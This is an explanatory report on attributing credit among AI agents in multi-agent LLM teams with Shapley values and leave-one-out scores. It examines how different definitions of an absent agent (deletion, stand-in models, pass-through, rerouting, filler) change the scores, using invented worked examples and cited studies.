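# What counts as an absent agent when Shapley values score a team of AI agents

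## AI agent teams, coalitions and the Shapley value

A team of AI agents is a group of programs that work together on one task, each built around a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). The Shapley value is a formula from game theory that divides a group's result among its members according to how much each of them adds. Researchers apply it to agent teams to learn which agents help, which are idle and which do harm. The calculation compares results with an agent present to results with that agent absent, but it is not obvious what "absent" means for software. Something else may run in the agent's place, or nothing may, and the choice changes the scores. In this report, "baseline" means whatever runs in an absent agent's place, including nothing.

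### What an agent team consists of

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as having four parts: a language model that reasons, tools it can call (such as web search or running code), a memory, and a decision rule that turns the history so far into the next action. The agent makes a tool call, the environment returns an observation, and both go into the history, which the model reads before the agent acts again. An agent that reviews its own work is still a single agent on this definition, because one model instance makes every decision. A team has at least two agents, which communicate through messages, shared memory or an orchestrator, which is an agent that assigns subtasks to the others and assembles the final answer.

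Each member usually has a role, which the developer writes into its prompt (its standing instructions). In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a stock-trading team of seven agents in three layers. Three analysts read news, price history and company accounts. Three other agents receive the analysts' summaries, but not the raw data, and write a bullish, a bearish and a neutral outlook. A trader agent reads the three outlooks and decides what to buy or sell.

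Four communication structures recur in the research. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a simple rule picks the output. For example, *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the first successful attempt, or the first completed one if none succeeds. In a decentralized (peer-to-peer) team, all agents work in parallel and share their findings with all the others between rounds. In a centralized team, all communication goes through an orchestrator. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also direct links among the workers.

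Adding agents does not reliably improve a team. Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations on six benchmarks with the same tools, prompts and computing budget, and compared each team with a single agent. Teams ranged from 80.8% better on financial reasoning, which splits well into parts, to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralized teams, because an orchestrator can catch an error before it reaches the answer.

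### Why people score the members

Researchers most often compute Shapley values for a team of AI agents to find the weakest agent. Xia and colleagues compute a Shapley value for every agent in each evaluation period and pick the agent with the lowest value. If that value falls below a threshold, another model analyzes the agent's successes and failures and adds the lessons to the agent's prompt.

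Other papers divide reward and blame among the agents, mostly to train them. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), each agent's reward depends on its share of the team's total, and a negative score marks an agent whose actions made the team worse. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) mixes the scores with equal weights, makes some further adjustments, and uses the results to weight the agents in later decisions. Every agent consumes paid computation, so *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) subtracts each agent's running cost before computing the scores. It also proposes predicting an agent's score in advance to decide whether to call it.

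### Coalitions and the formula

A coalition is any subset S of the team's agents that the researcher counts as present. Its value, v(S), is the average result when only those agents are present. The result is usually task success, but Lu and colleagues point out that it could also be token usage (the amount of text the models process) or failure rate. They average over tasks, and over repeated runs because language models give different answers to the same input. Agent i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the change in value when it joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

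That change depends on who is there already. A proofreader adds nothing to an empty office and a good deal to an office with a writer in it. The Shapley value therefore averages over all the coalitions an agent could join. For a team N of n agents, the score of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The factor with the factorials looks forbidding, but Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it a simple reading. Suppose the agents arrive in a random order, every order being equally likely. The factor is the probability that exactly the agents in S arrive before i.

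The whole calculation is short for a team of two agents. In an invented example, a solver and a checker take a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Together they get 80% of the questions right, while the solver alone gets 60% and the checker alone gets 35%. With neither agent present, the system always outputs option A, which is right 25% of the time.

| Order of arrival | Solver adds | Checker adds |
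|---|---|---|
| Solver, then checker | 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| Checker, then solver | 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The case for this particular average is axiomatic. No other way of dividing the result satisfies all of the following conditions, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) set out in *Explaining by Removing*, a study of methods for explaining machine-learning models:

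- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the value of the full team minus the value with nobody present.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player (or dummy): an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if the result is the sum of two measures, an agent's score is the sum of its scores on each.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley needed only three axioms to define the value in 1953. According to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, his efficiency axiom applied to any group that accounts for the whole result by itself, and it implied that anyone outside such a group gets nothing.

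Efficiency means that the agents' scores add up to the full team's result minus the empty team's score, v(∅). Many texts, including *Market Regime Council*, set v(∅) = 0 by convention, so the scores add up to the full team's result. In the example, the empty team earns 0.25 from a fixed guess, so the scores add up to 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. If the researcher had set v(∅) to zero, the solver would get 0.525 and the checker 0.275. Both scores would be 0.125 higher because the empty team enters every agent's formula exactly once, with weight 1/n. The ranking and the gap between the two agents would stay the same, but the checker's share of the total would rise from 27% to 34%, which matters if somebody pays out rewards in proportion to the scores.

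### Leave-one-out and the price of 2ⁿ coalitions

Leave-one-out takes less computation than the Shapley value because it measures each agent's contribution to only one coalition, the one made up of all the other agents. An agent's score is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the change in the result when that agent is absent and all the others stay. The solver's score is 0.45 and the checker's is 0.20, which sum to 0.65, more than the 0.55 there is to divide. *The Shapley Value*, a lecture by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case. If the full team of n agents earns 1 and every smaller coalition earns 0, each member's leave-one-out score is 1, so the scores sum to n when there is only 1 to divide. The Shapley value gives each member 1/n.

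Redundancy distorts leave-one-out scores in the opposite direction. Two agents that do the same job equally well both score zero, because removing either one alone doesn't change the team's result. The Shapley value splits the credit between exact duplicates, since whichever joins first gets the full contribution and each joins first in half of the orderings. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* is therefore wrong about exact duplicates when it states that an agent earns almost nothing under the Shapley value by duplicating another's work.

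Lu and colleagues encountered this problem on WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, where two of their agents had the same role. Leave-one-out scored most agents near zero, and its rankings agreed poorly with the Shapley rankings (rank correlations of 0.10 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement). Averaged over their four benchmarks, the correlation was higher, at 0.66 to 0.82, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than the methods that run many coalitions.

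Leave-one-out takes far fewer runs than the full Shapley calculation because a team of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions. Six agents make 64 coalitions, and running each on 100 tasks, three times over, takes 19,200 team runs. Leave-one-out takes 2,100, for the full team and the six teams with one agent absent. Twenty agents would make more than a million coalitions. For larger teams, researchers sample random arrival orders instead of going through them all, or use a method close to leave-one-out. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains a planner and its worker agents together, calls the full calculation intractable and scores each worker by the reward of the actual run minus the reward with that worker masked.

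### The missing player

All of this presupposes the numbers v(S), which Shapley's theory takes as given. *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value* (Dubey, 2018) traces how that came about. In a 1951 working paper, Shapley still stated as an explicit "Axiom I" that the value depends only on what each coalition is worth, whatever economic or engineering arrangement lies behind those worths. The later version made this part of the definition, and Dubey writes that the axiom has "sunk into the subconscious of the subject".

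Leaving absence undefined does little harm in the economic games for which the theory was developed. In those games, v(S) is the payoff that a coalition S can guarantee its members, and partners who are thinking of leaving a firm can estimate what they would earn on their own. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day, and nobody has to specify what a missing employee is.

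With software agents, somebody has to decide what absence means, because v(S) exists only once something has run and produced a result. If the trader is absent from the trading team, no agent receives the three outlooks and no trade happens. Xia and colleagues measure a coalition by its Sharpe ratio, the return above a risk-free rate divided by how much returns fluctuate, and for a team that never trades the divisor is zero. Such a coalition is non-runnable, meaning it cannot produce an output because a needed agent is absent. If the news analyst is absent instead, the team still runs, but the three outlook agents are set up to receive a news summary. They might get a blank, yesterday's summary, the raw news feed, or a summary by a cheaper model, and each option gives a different v(S). The question nearly disappears only in the independent wiring, where no agent waits for another's message.

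The Shapley axioms determine how to divide a given set of coalition values, but not where those values come from. Two researchers with different baselines for an absent agent can therefore each compute the unique Shapley value for their baseline and disagree about which agent is best. Lu and colleagues include the rules for absent agents in their definition of the team, along with roles and message routes, for this reason.

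Researchers who explain machine-learning models faced the same problem earlier. They wanted to score a model's inputs, such as the age and blood pressure from which it predicts a disease, and treated each input as a player. But most models need every input to produce a prediction. Covert and colleagues observe that researchers must therefore first "establish a convention" for removing an input, and they catalogue the conventions behind 26 methods. Some methods set the input to zero or to a default value, such as grey pixels in an image. Others average the prediction over replacement values drawn from data, or train a separate model for every subset of inputs. Covert and colleagues also propose that an input is genuinely removed only if changing it leaves the output unchanged. Blurring part of an image fails this test because a blurred mountain is still recognizable. Chen and colleagues add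 that the choice of baseline heavily influences the scores and that a neutral baseline may not exist.

Agent teams are harder in one respect. A model's other inputs stay fixed when one of them goes, whereas the remaining agents may respond to the gap, by asking for the missing message, guessing at its content or doing the work themselves. The possible baselines for an agent are these:

- Deletion: the agent leaves the run and nothing takes its place; a non-runnable coalition then needs a value by decree, usually zero.
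- Null message: an empty or fixed placeholder stands where the agent's message would have stood.
- Silent or random stand-in: a substitute holds the agent's place and does nothing, or acts at random.
- Different model as stand-in: another, often weaker, model takes over the same role, prompt and tools.
- Pass-through: the agent's input goes unchanged to whoever would have read its output.
- Rerouting: another agent that is present takes on the absent agent's role.
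- Resampling: the agent stays, and another message it could have written replaces one that it did write.
- Simulated removal: a language model estimates the result without the agent, and nobody re-runs the team.

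## One team scored under five meanings of absence

This example uses an invented team and invented numbers to show how these baselines affect the scores. Three agents work in sequence on programming tasks. The planner, P, reads the task and writes a plan. The coder, C, turns the plan into a program. The reviewer, R, corrects the program and then submits or rejects it. Together they solve 80% of the tasks in all five cases below, which differ only in what "absent" means.

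### Five baselines for the same team

Under **strict deletion**, any missing agent breaks the run because each agent needs the message of the agent before it, so the coalition gets a value of zero by rule. Xia and colleagues' rules for their trading team have this effect on a simple chain. A coalition has value only if it contains the agent that produces the final output, at least one agent that reads outside data, and an unbroken path of messages between the two. 49 of the trading team's 128 coalitions qualify because the team has parallel branches, while only the full team qualifies in the chain from P to C to R.

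Under **pass-through**, the coder (C) receives the task description if P is absent, and C's program goes out without a review if R is absent. C alone solves 50% of the tasks, P and C solve 60%, and C and R solve 70%. Without C, the team submits a plan or the task description instead of a program and fails every time, so these zeros are measured rather than assigned by definition.

*Learning What to Skip* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pass-through in a workflow with a planner, two executors that each attempt the task, a verifier and a summarizer. Skipping the verifier sends the executors' answers straight to the next stage, and skipping the summarizer makes the verifier's answer the final one. The paper removes one component at a time, which is enough for leave-one-out scores. Shapley scores for the invented team also need v(C), the team's score when both of the coder's neighbours are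 absent.

**Coin-tossing reviewer.** This is the same as pass-through, except that when R is absent, a stand-in tosses a coin for each program, submitting it unread on heads and rejecting it on tails. This halves the success rate without R, to 25% for C alone and 30% for P and C. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) had already tried three such substitutes for an absent player in games, which were random actions, no action, and the actions of another player who is present.

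**Weaker models.** A weaker model fills each empty seat, with the same role and prompt. Three weaker models together solve 40% of the tasks. Putting the original model back adds 5 percentage points in the planner's seat, 20 in the coder's and 15 in the reviewer's, regardless of which models fill the other seats. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds coalitions this way from the planning, reasoning, action and reflection parts of a single agent. A small open model, Llama3-8b-instruct, runs every part by default, and the model under test takes over the parts in the coalition.

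**Rerouting.** All three agents run on the same model, and the agents present take over the missing roles and their tools. One agent alone solves 70% of the tasks, two solve 75%, and an empty team solves none. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives conditions under which one model playing every role behaves exactly like the full team. The tools must return the same result for the same input, the choice of the next role must depend only on the visible history and tool results, and the model must either answer deterministically or use the same random numbers. One agent would then solve 80%, the same as the full team. The example instead assumes a small loss, which might occur if one agent had to fit three roles into its own step limit.

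The coalition values for all five cases are as follows.

| Agents present | Strict deletion | Pass-through | Coin-tossing reviewer | Weaker models | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| P, C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| P, R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C, R | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
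| P, C, R | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Three agents can arrive in six orders. The coder comes first in two of them and last in two. In the other two it comes second, once after P and once after R. Its Shapley value under pass-through is therefore

φ_C = ⅓ × 0.50 + ⅙ × 0.60 + ⅙ × 0.70 + ⅓ × 0.80 = 0.65

because C adds the coalition's entire value whenever it joins. The same calculation for each agent and each baseline gives these scores, with small rounding differences in the sums:

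| Score | Strict deletion | Pass-through | Coin-tossing reviewer | Weaker models | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, P | 0.267 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.267 |
| Shapley, C | 0.267 | 0.650 | 0.517 | 0.200 | 0.267 |
| Shapley, R | 0.267 | 0.100 | 0.242 | 0.150 | 0.267 |
| Shapley, sum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Leave-one-out, P | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out, C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
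| Leave-one-out, R | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out, sum | 2.40 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

### Why the scores differ

Strict deletion and rerouting both give every agent 0.267. Under strict deletion, the last agent to join adds the whole 0.80, because the team needs every agent. Under rerouting, the first agent adds 0.70 and each later one adds 0.05, because any agent can do most of the work alone. Every agent joins first, second and last equally often, so each averages a third of 0.80 in both cases.

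This result follows from the symmetry and efficiency axioms. If the agents are interchangeable and the empty team earns nothing, each agent gets a third of 0.80, no matter how well one or two agents do without the rest. A developer who saw only the Shapley scores could not tell a team that solves nothing when any one member is missing from a team that could lose two members and still solve 70% of its tasks. The leave-one-out scores would show the difference, since they are 0.80 for the first team and 0.05 for the second.

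One agent's baseline can change another agent's score, as the example of the coin-tossing reviewer shows. The planner and coder do the same work as under pass-through, and so does the reviewer when it is present. Yet the coder's Shapley value falls from 0.65 to 0.517 and the planner's from 0.05 to 0.042. In half of the arrival orders, the coder joins before the reviewer, while the coin-tosser is standing in for the reviewer and throwing away half of the coder's correct programs. The planner loses only in the order coder, planner, reviewer, where its plan improves the result by 5 points rather than 10. The reviewer gains the 0.142 that the other two lose, because the three scores must add up to 0.80.

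The leave-one-out scores of P and C don't change, because R is present both before and after either of them leaves. An agent's leave-one-out score depends only on its own baseline, while its Shapley value depends on every agent's baseline. A researcher who deletes most agents but replaces one with a stand-in, perhaps because the team can't run without that role, may therefore change all the Shapley values.

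When a weaker model stands in for each absent agent, the scores measure how much better the original models are than their stand-ins. The scores add up to 0.40, the original team's improvement over a team of only stand-ins. The coder gets 0.20 because its model is that much better at coding than the weaker one. If the stand-ins were as good as the originals, every agent would score zero, even though the team would still need an agent to write the program. Leave-one-out and Shapley scores agree here only because each original model adds the same amount to every coalition.

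The coder (C) ranks first, R second and P third under pass-through, the coin-tossing reviewer and weaker models. But the coder's share of the total falls from 81% to 65% to 50% across the three. In real teams, too, Lu and colleagues found different patterns of credit when they deleted agents than when they replaced the agents' models.

### What a definition of absence has to fix

Coalition values depend on how the team is structured as well as on the baseline. Lu and colleagues deleted agents from a team of a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer that solves competitive programming problems. Only the coder can edit the program, and every coalition without it scores zero, as under pass-through in the example. In the versions of the team where agents communicate, they all work on one shared copy of the program, so the team can still submit a program when the reviewer is deleted. Deletion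 breaks a chain of messages but may do little damage to a team with a shared workspace.

Two researchers can expect the same coalition values only if they agree on seven things: the message slot and prompt template, tools and permissions, memory, turn order and routing, voting thresholds, the token or time budget freed by an absent agent, and what happens when no agents are left.

Suppose the coder's prompt contains the words "Implement this plan", followed by the planner's message. When P is absent, the researcher can leave the slot blank, write "no plan available", cut the instruction or insert the task description. The coder then reads a different prompt in each case and may write a different program. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a null message shifts what later agents read by an amount that more runs do not reduce.

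The definition must also specify which messages the team writes again. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* proposes replaying the original run up to the absent agent's first turn. The agents that are present then write new messages, while the absent agent either does nothing, is replaced by a frozen reference model or has its output masked. In the invented team, an absent reviewer therefore leaves the plan and the first version of the program unchanged, while an absent planner changes everything from the start. The three ways of handling the absent agent can produce different results. In the paper's example, a database agent runs queries for an analyst. A frozen model in its place might still fetch the data, but if the agent does nothing, the analyst gets none.

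Tools matter as much as messages, because a role may be useless without them. If the reviewer took over the coder's role but not its permission to edit, the 0.70 that R scores alone under rerouting would drop to zero. Lu and colleagues give each agent a list of permitted tools. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks, some of which are deliberately impossible, only the validator agent may declare a task impossible. Without the validator, the team can't report that such a task has no solution, however well the other agents reason. Part of the validator's score therefore comes from its permission, which the developer could have given to any other agent.

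Memory can keep an absent agent's work in the system. The medical team that Lu and colleagues examined stores experience from 600 earlier consultations, including reasoning extracted from each doctor agent. If the researcher deletes a doctor agent but keeps the store, later runs can still draw on that doctor's past reasoning. Clearing the store would prevent this, but rebuilding it without the doctor would mean repeating the consultations.

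Memory also changes the scores of agents that are present. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents of different sizes bid for tasks, score the bids as a jury and use memory to refine their bids. Adding the memory consistently lowered the largest agent's Shapley value and generally raised those of the smaller agents.

Whenever somebody assigns the work, turn order and routing need a rule for absences. Lu and colleagues use an orchestrator that writes one subtask for each worker slot. If it isn't told that a worker is absent, it assigns part of the task to an empty slot. If it is told, it can divide the task differently, which changes the other workers' instructions. Rerouting also needs a rule for who takes over. With R absent, P could review a program it did not write, or C could review its own.

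A re-run should also start from the same state as the original. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues require that the record contain every tool result, memory entry and routing decision that affects what follows, and that the system restore them before the run continues. Where a component is truly random, a fresh draw can replace the recorded one, though this adds noise.

When a team votes, the researcher must decide whether absent agents still count toward the total. The peer-to-peer teams of Lu and colleagues stop once they reach a consensus threshold of 0.7. If the threshold means the share of agents that agree, a team of five needs four votes. With one agent absent, three votes are enough if only the agents present count, but all four must agree if the total stays at five. With a total of five, two agents could never reach the threshold, so they would always continue to the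 limit of five rounds.

Removing an agent can also remove a judge of other agents' work. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, an absent agent takes no part in the bidding, the jury or the memory-based refinement. When the system ran without memory, the largest agent had the highest Shapley value even where the system did not select it most often, which the paper attributes to its work on the jury. Its score would presumably have been lower if it had stayed on the jury while "absent".

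An absent agent's tokens and time go unspent, so it is easy to overlook that the team has a smaller budget. In the independent teams of Lu and colleagues, each worker takes at most five steps, so a team of five has up to 25 steps and a team of four has up to 20. Since one success is enough, a worker's score includes the value of an extra try that another worker might have made just as well.

Such extra computation can account for a large part of a team's apparent advantage. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens (the text a model produces while reasoning) on questions that require several linked steps, and the single agents matched or outperformed the teams. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) compares published results on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. One answer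 from one model was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five independent answers 74.7%. Whether the debate appears to help or hurt therefore depends on whether it is compared with the single answer or the vote.

Suppose the agents present in the invented team may spend the whole team's tokens under pass-through, and the coder uses them to write and test several programs. If v(C) and v(PC) rise to 0.65 and v(CR) rises to 0.75, the planner's Shapley value falls from 0.05 to 0.017 and the reviewer's from 0.10 to 0.067. A fixed budget has to specify which resources it covers, since a team can match another in tokens and still take longer or cost more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tracks six resources separately: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to external tools.

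The empty team also needs a value. Lu and colleagues assign zero when no worker or orchestrator remains. Heuillet and colleagues also set the empty coalition's value to zero, although players who all act at random can still earn a reward. Yang and colleagues don't need such a rule, because their default model still runs all four parts of the agent when the coalition is empty.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* states that the agents' scores add up to the full team's reward, but it also permits a frozen reference model as the baseline. Both can hold only if a team of all frozen models earns zero reward. With the weaker models in the example, the scores would add up to 0.40, half of the team's reward of 0.80.

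## The case for deleting the agent

A frozen or weaker model that replaces an absent agent has its own abilities, which affect every score. Deletion avoids this problem because nothing replaces the agent. It is the closest software equivalent to a player's absence, and Lu and colleagues note that it matches the removal of a player in classical game theory.

Deletion also has a practical advantage, because the team without the agent is a system that somebody could use. Suppose a team solves 60% of its tasks with no reviewer, 55% with its current reviewer and 45% with a weaker model as reviewer. The current reviewer scores +10 points compared with the weaker model but −5 under deletion, and from the second score the developer learns that the team would do better without a reviewer. Lu and colleagues saw something similar on WorkBench, where deleting the agent that looked most harmful raised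 the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token usage by 26.5%.

Deletion also means researchers don't have to agree on a substitute, but they still have to agree on what the remaining agents receive and how to score a team that cannot finish.

### Ways of deleting an agent

The most thorough way to make an agent absent is to take it off the roster. This removes its messages, tools and votes, and no other agent expects to hear from it.

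Another way is to keep the agent's slot in the other agents' prompts and put a null message there. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues treat deletion this way. They object that it changes what later agents read and that the score reflects the agent's presence rather than the message it wrote. But a developer deciding whether to keep an agent wants to know what its presence is worth. A more practical problem is that other agents may treat the blank as meaningful. If the reviewer's slot is empty, the next agent might take the silence as approval, or conclude that the review failed and do one itself.

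*Who Deserves the Reward?* applies deletion to a finished run. It masks one worker in the record and preserves the environment, the other agents and their interactions, so the others have little chance to make up for the missing worker. Because the planner's influence runs through the subtasks it gives to the workers, it receives a share of their average credit instead of its own deletion score. Negative credits count as zero in that average, so a harmful worker lowers the planner's credit no more than an idle one does.

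After training with these rewards, 12.96% of the workers had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit. For the remaining 83% or so, masking the worker did not change whether the final answer was right. The paper suggests that much of this work was redundant or neutral. Masking one worker at a time cannot distinguish the two, because duplicated work and useless work both get zero credit.

None of this helps if the absent agent is the one that produces the team's output. The researcher then has to give the coalition a value without running it.

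### HiveMind's rules for teams that cannot run

HiveMind, the trading system that Xia and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, has explicit rules for this. Its scoring method, DAG-Shapley, relies on the fact that information in the team flows in one direction. (DAG stands for "directed acyclic graph", a network of one-way links without loops.) With three analysts, three outlook agents and one trader, the team has 128 coalitions, and the three conditions for a runnable one exclude most of them:

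- Endpoint rule (the trader is present): excludes 64 coalitions.
- Source rule (at least one analyst is present): excludes 8 more.
- Connectivity rule (an unbroken chain leads from an analyst to the trader): excludes another 7, which have analysts but no outlook agent.

The other 49 coalitions can run. In these, deleting agents shortens the roster, so an outlook agent receives fewer summaries. The 79 excluded coalitions each get a value of zero without being run.

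The method also saves model calls by reusing answers. An analyst reads the same data whoever else is present, so the three analysts need only one call each. An outlook agent's answer depends on which analysts are present, and there are 7 possible groups of analysts, so the three outlook agents need 21 calls. The trader needs one call for each of the 49 coalitions. That makes 73 calls, compared with 448 if every agent ran afresh in each of the 64 coalitions it belongs to. Skipping the excluded coalitions would reduce the count to 217, and reuse removes the other 144 calls.

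Reuse is valid only if an agent gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. Xia and colleagues therefore assume this and run the model at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. A drawback is that one poor summary from an analyst can affect 28 of the 49 coalitions, since they all reuse it.

Every five trading days, the system computes the Sharpe ratio of each runnable coalition and puts all the values, including the zeros, into the Shapley formula. Xia and colleagues report that the scores were identical to those from the classical calculation in every scenario they tested. We would expect this if the classical calculation also gives the 79 coalitions a value of zero. The match supports the shortcut, but it is not evidence that zero is the right value.

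### The zero is also a baseline

Xia and colleagues don't discuss how the zero affects individual agents, but some of its effects follow from their rules. Every coalition without the trader is worth zero, which gives the trader a veto over the team's value. Suppose that all 49 runnable coalitions trade equally well, with a Sharpe ratio of 1. If the agents arrive in a random order, the trader adds 1 whenever at least one analyst and one outlook agent are already there. The chance that no analyst has arrived before the trader is 1/4, and the same is true of the outlook agents. The chance that nobody at all has arrived is 1/7. The trader's Shapley value is therefore

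φ = 1 − (1/4 + 1/4 − 1/7) = 9/14 ≈ 0.643

and the other six agents get 0.060 each. The trader scores almost eleven times as much as an analyst, and nothing in the example depends on the trader being good at its job.

When the team loses money, the trader's veto lowers the trader's score. Between January and March 2025, the HiveMind team without prompt updates had a Sharpe ratio of −2.78 on shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. A coalition that cannot run is worth zero, which is higher than this team's value. If every runnable coalition had done equally badly, the trader would have scored −1.787 and each of the others −0.165. HiveMind picks the lowest-scoring agent for a prompt update, so it would have picked the trader only because the team cannot trade without one.

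Ranking an idle team above one that lost 42% of its money makes some sense. But a Sharpe ratio of zero describes an investor whose average return equals the risk-free rate, and other defaults are just as plausible. For example, the absent team might have held Nvidia shares, which had a Sharpe ratio of −0.94 over the same months. The table shows the scores for three defaults, again assuming that every runnable coalition has a ratio of −2.78.

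| Value of a coalition that cannot run | Trader | Each other agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as in HiveMind | −1.787 | −0.165 | −2.78 |
| −0.94, holding the shares | −1.183 | −0.110 | −1.84 |
| −3, an arbitrary penalty | +0.141 | +0.013 | +0.22 |

With the penalty, the trader goes from the worst agent to the best, although no trade has changed.

Giving a zero to a team that cannot run causes less trouble with success rates, because they can't fall below zero and so that team never outranks one that can run. But if a researcher scored agents by failure rate or token usage, where lower is better, the same zero would be the best possible score.

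### Deleting an agent that has several jobs

Some agents help a team without producing its final output, and deletion can give them credit for that help. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, four models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters bid for each task by submitting a short plan, and only the winner carries it out. Deleting a model removes it from the jury and the memory as well as from the bidding.

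The smallest model, 4B, rarely won coding tasks. Its cumulative share of wins on them rose from 1.4% early in the test to 5.3% at the end. Yet it received 25.0% of the Shapley credit on coding tasks that take a person between 30 seconds and 2.5 minutes, and 9.3% on the hardest ones, which take up to an hour. The paper attributes this credit to the model's work as a judge and its contributions to the memory.

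A simpler explanation for the 4B model's credit on easy tasks is that the Shapley value includes the coalition in which it is alone and wins every auction by default. On the easiest coding tasks, the 4B model on its own is about 92% as accurate as the largest model, so it solves roughly 87% of them. If an auction without agents is worth zero, this coalition gives the 4B model about 22% of the total credit in the version without memory, where its entire share was 23.2%. By this estimate, nearly all of its credit on these tasks comes from solving them alone, and very little from judging the larger models' plans.

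Memory matters much more on the hardest coding tasks, where the 4B model's share was zero without it. The other agents may have learned from the 4B model's plans, or the 4B model may have improved its own bids. Deleting the agent from everything at once can't separate these explanations. A researcher would have to delete it from one job at a time.

### Separating content from length

Deleting a message also shortens the prompt of every agent that would have read it. This can change the result regardless of what the message said, since a long prompt may distract a model from relevant information.

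Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, measure the two effects separately. Their players are the parts of a skill, which is a file of instructions, examples and scripts that an agent reads before it starts a task. Their method, SkillSV, scores each part twice, once with the absent parts deleted and once with them replaced by neutral filler of the same length. The filler score is the value of the part's content. Subtracting the deletion score from the filler score gives the part's context cost, which is the harm it does by taking up space.

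Suppose a rule scores 5 points when measured by replacing it with filler and 2 points when measured by deleting it. Its content adds 5 points, but its length subtracts 3. An editor who might cut the rule after seeing only the 2 would try to shorten it after seeing both scores.

Li and colleagues gave a model these scores and had it edit four skills. The edited versions had 69% of the original tokens on average, and the success rate fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues call the compression lossless, but their tests can't establish that. On 62 mathematics problems, for instance, the success rate fell by 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 4.8.

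The split between content and length assumes, as Li and colleagues state, that the filler affects the agent only through its length. They don't use filler for the empty skill, because a document full of placeholders is not the same as no document. They also check that the parts' scores add up to the skill's measured benefit, and the totals are between 95% and 104% of it. But Shapley scores add up this way for any baseline, so the check provides little evidence about whether the filler is neutral.

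Researchers could do the same two calculations for agents. They could replace the planner's message with filler of the usual length to see how much of the planner's deletion score comes from giving the coder a shorter prompt.

SkillSV also avoids assigning zeros to broken coalitions. If a rule refers to a script, deleting the script leaves a reference to a file that doesn't exist. A leave-one-out score for the script then "measures breakage rather than contribution", as Li and colleagues put it. Their method uses only orders in which each part comes after everything it needs, so the script always joins before the rule, and every coalition scored is a usable skill. With no skill, the agent still attempts the task, and on spreadsheet problems it succeeded 27.5% of the time.

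This solution would need changes to work for HiveMind. A rule needs one particular script, whereas the trader needs any one of three outlook agents. The trader also could no longer arrive first, so the result would not be the ordinary Shapley value. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on how often their method samples each permitted order.

### An agent's work and its place in the team

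The main objection to deletion is that it mixes the quality of an agent's work with the agent's position in the team. Lu and colleagues make this point about zero values, which they say may combine an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. In their results, the orchestrator was worth 16 to 34 percentage points of task success under deletion, while giving it a different model changed success by only −4 to +3 points. The team needed an orchestrator, but its success depended little on which of the two models filled that role.

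Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) raise a broader objection in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They argue that a list of the agents present does not fully define what a researcher is measuring, because the same agents can produce different results if they act in a different order or their messages take different routes.

Fixing the order and the routes in advance removes the ambiguity, but the score still depends on them. If a developer adds a second trader to HiveMind, the first trader loses its veto and probably much of its score, even if it makes the same decisions as before.

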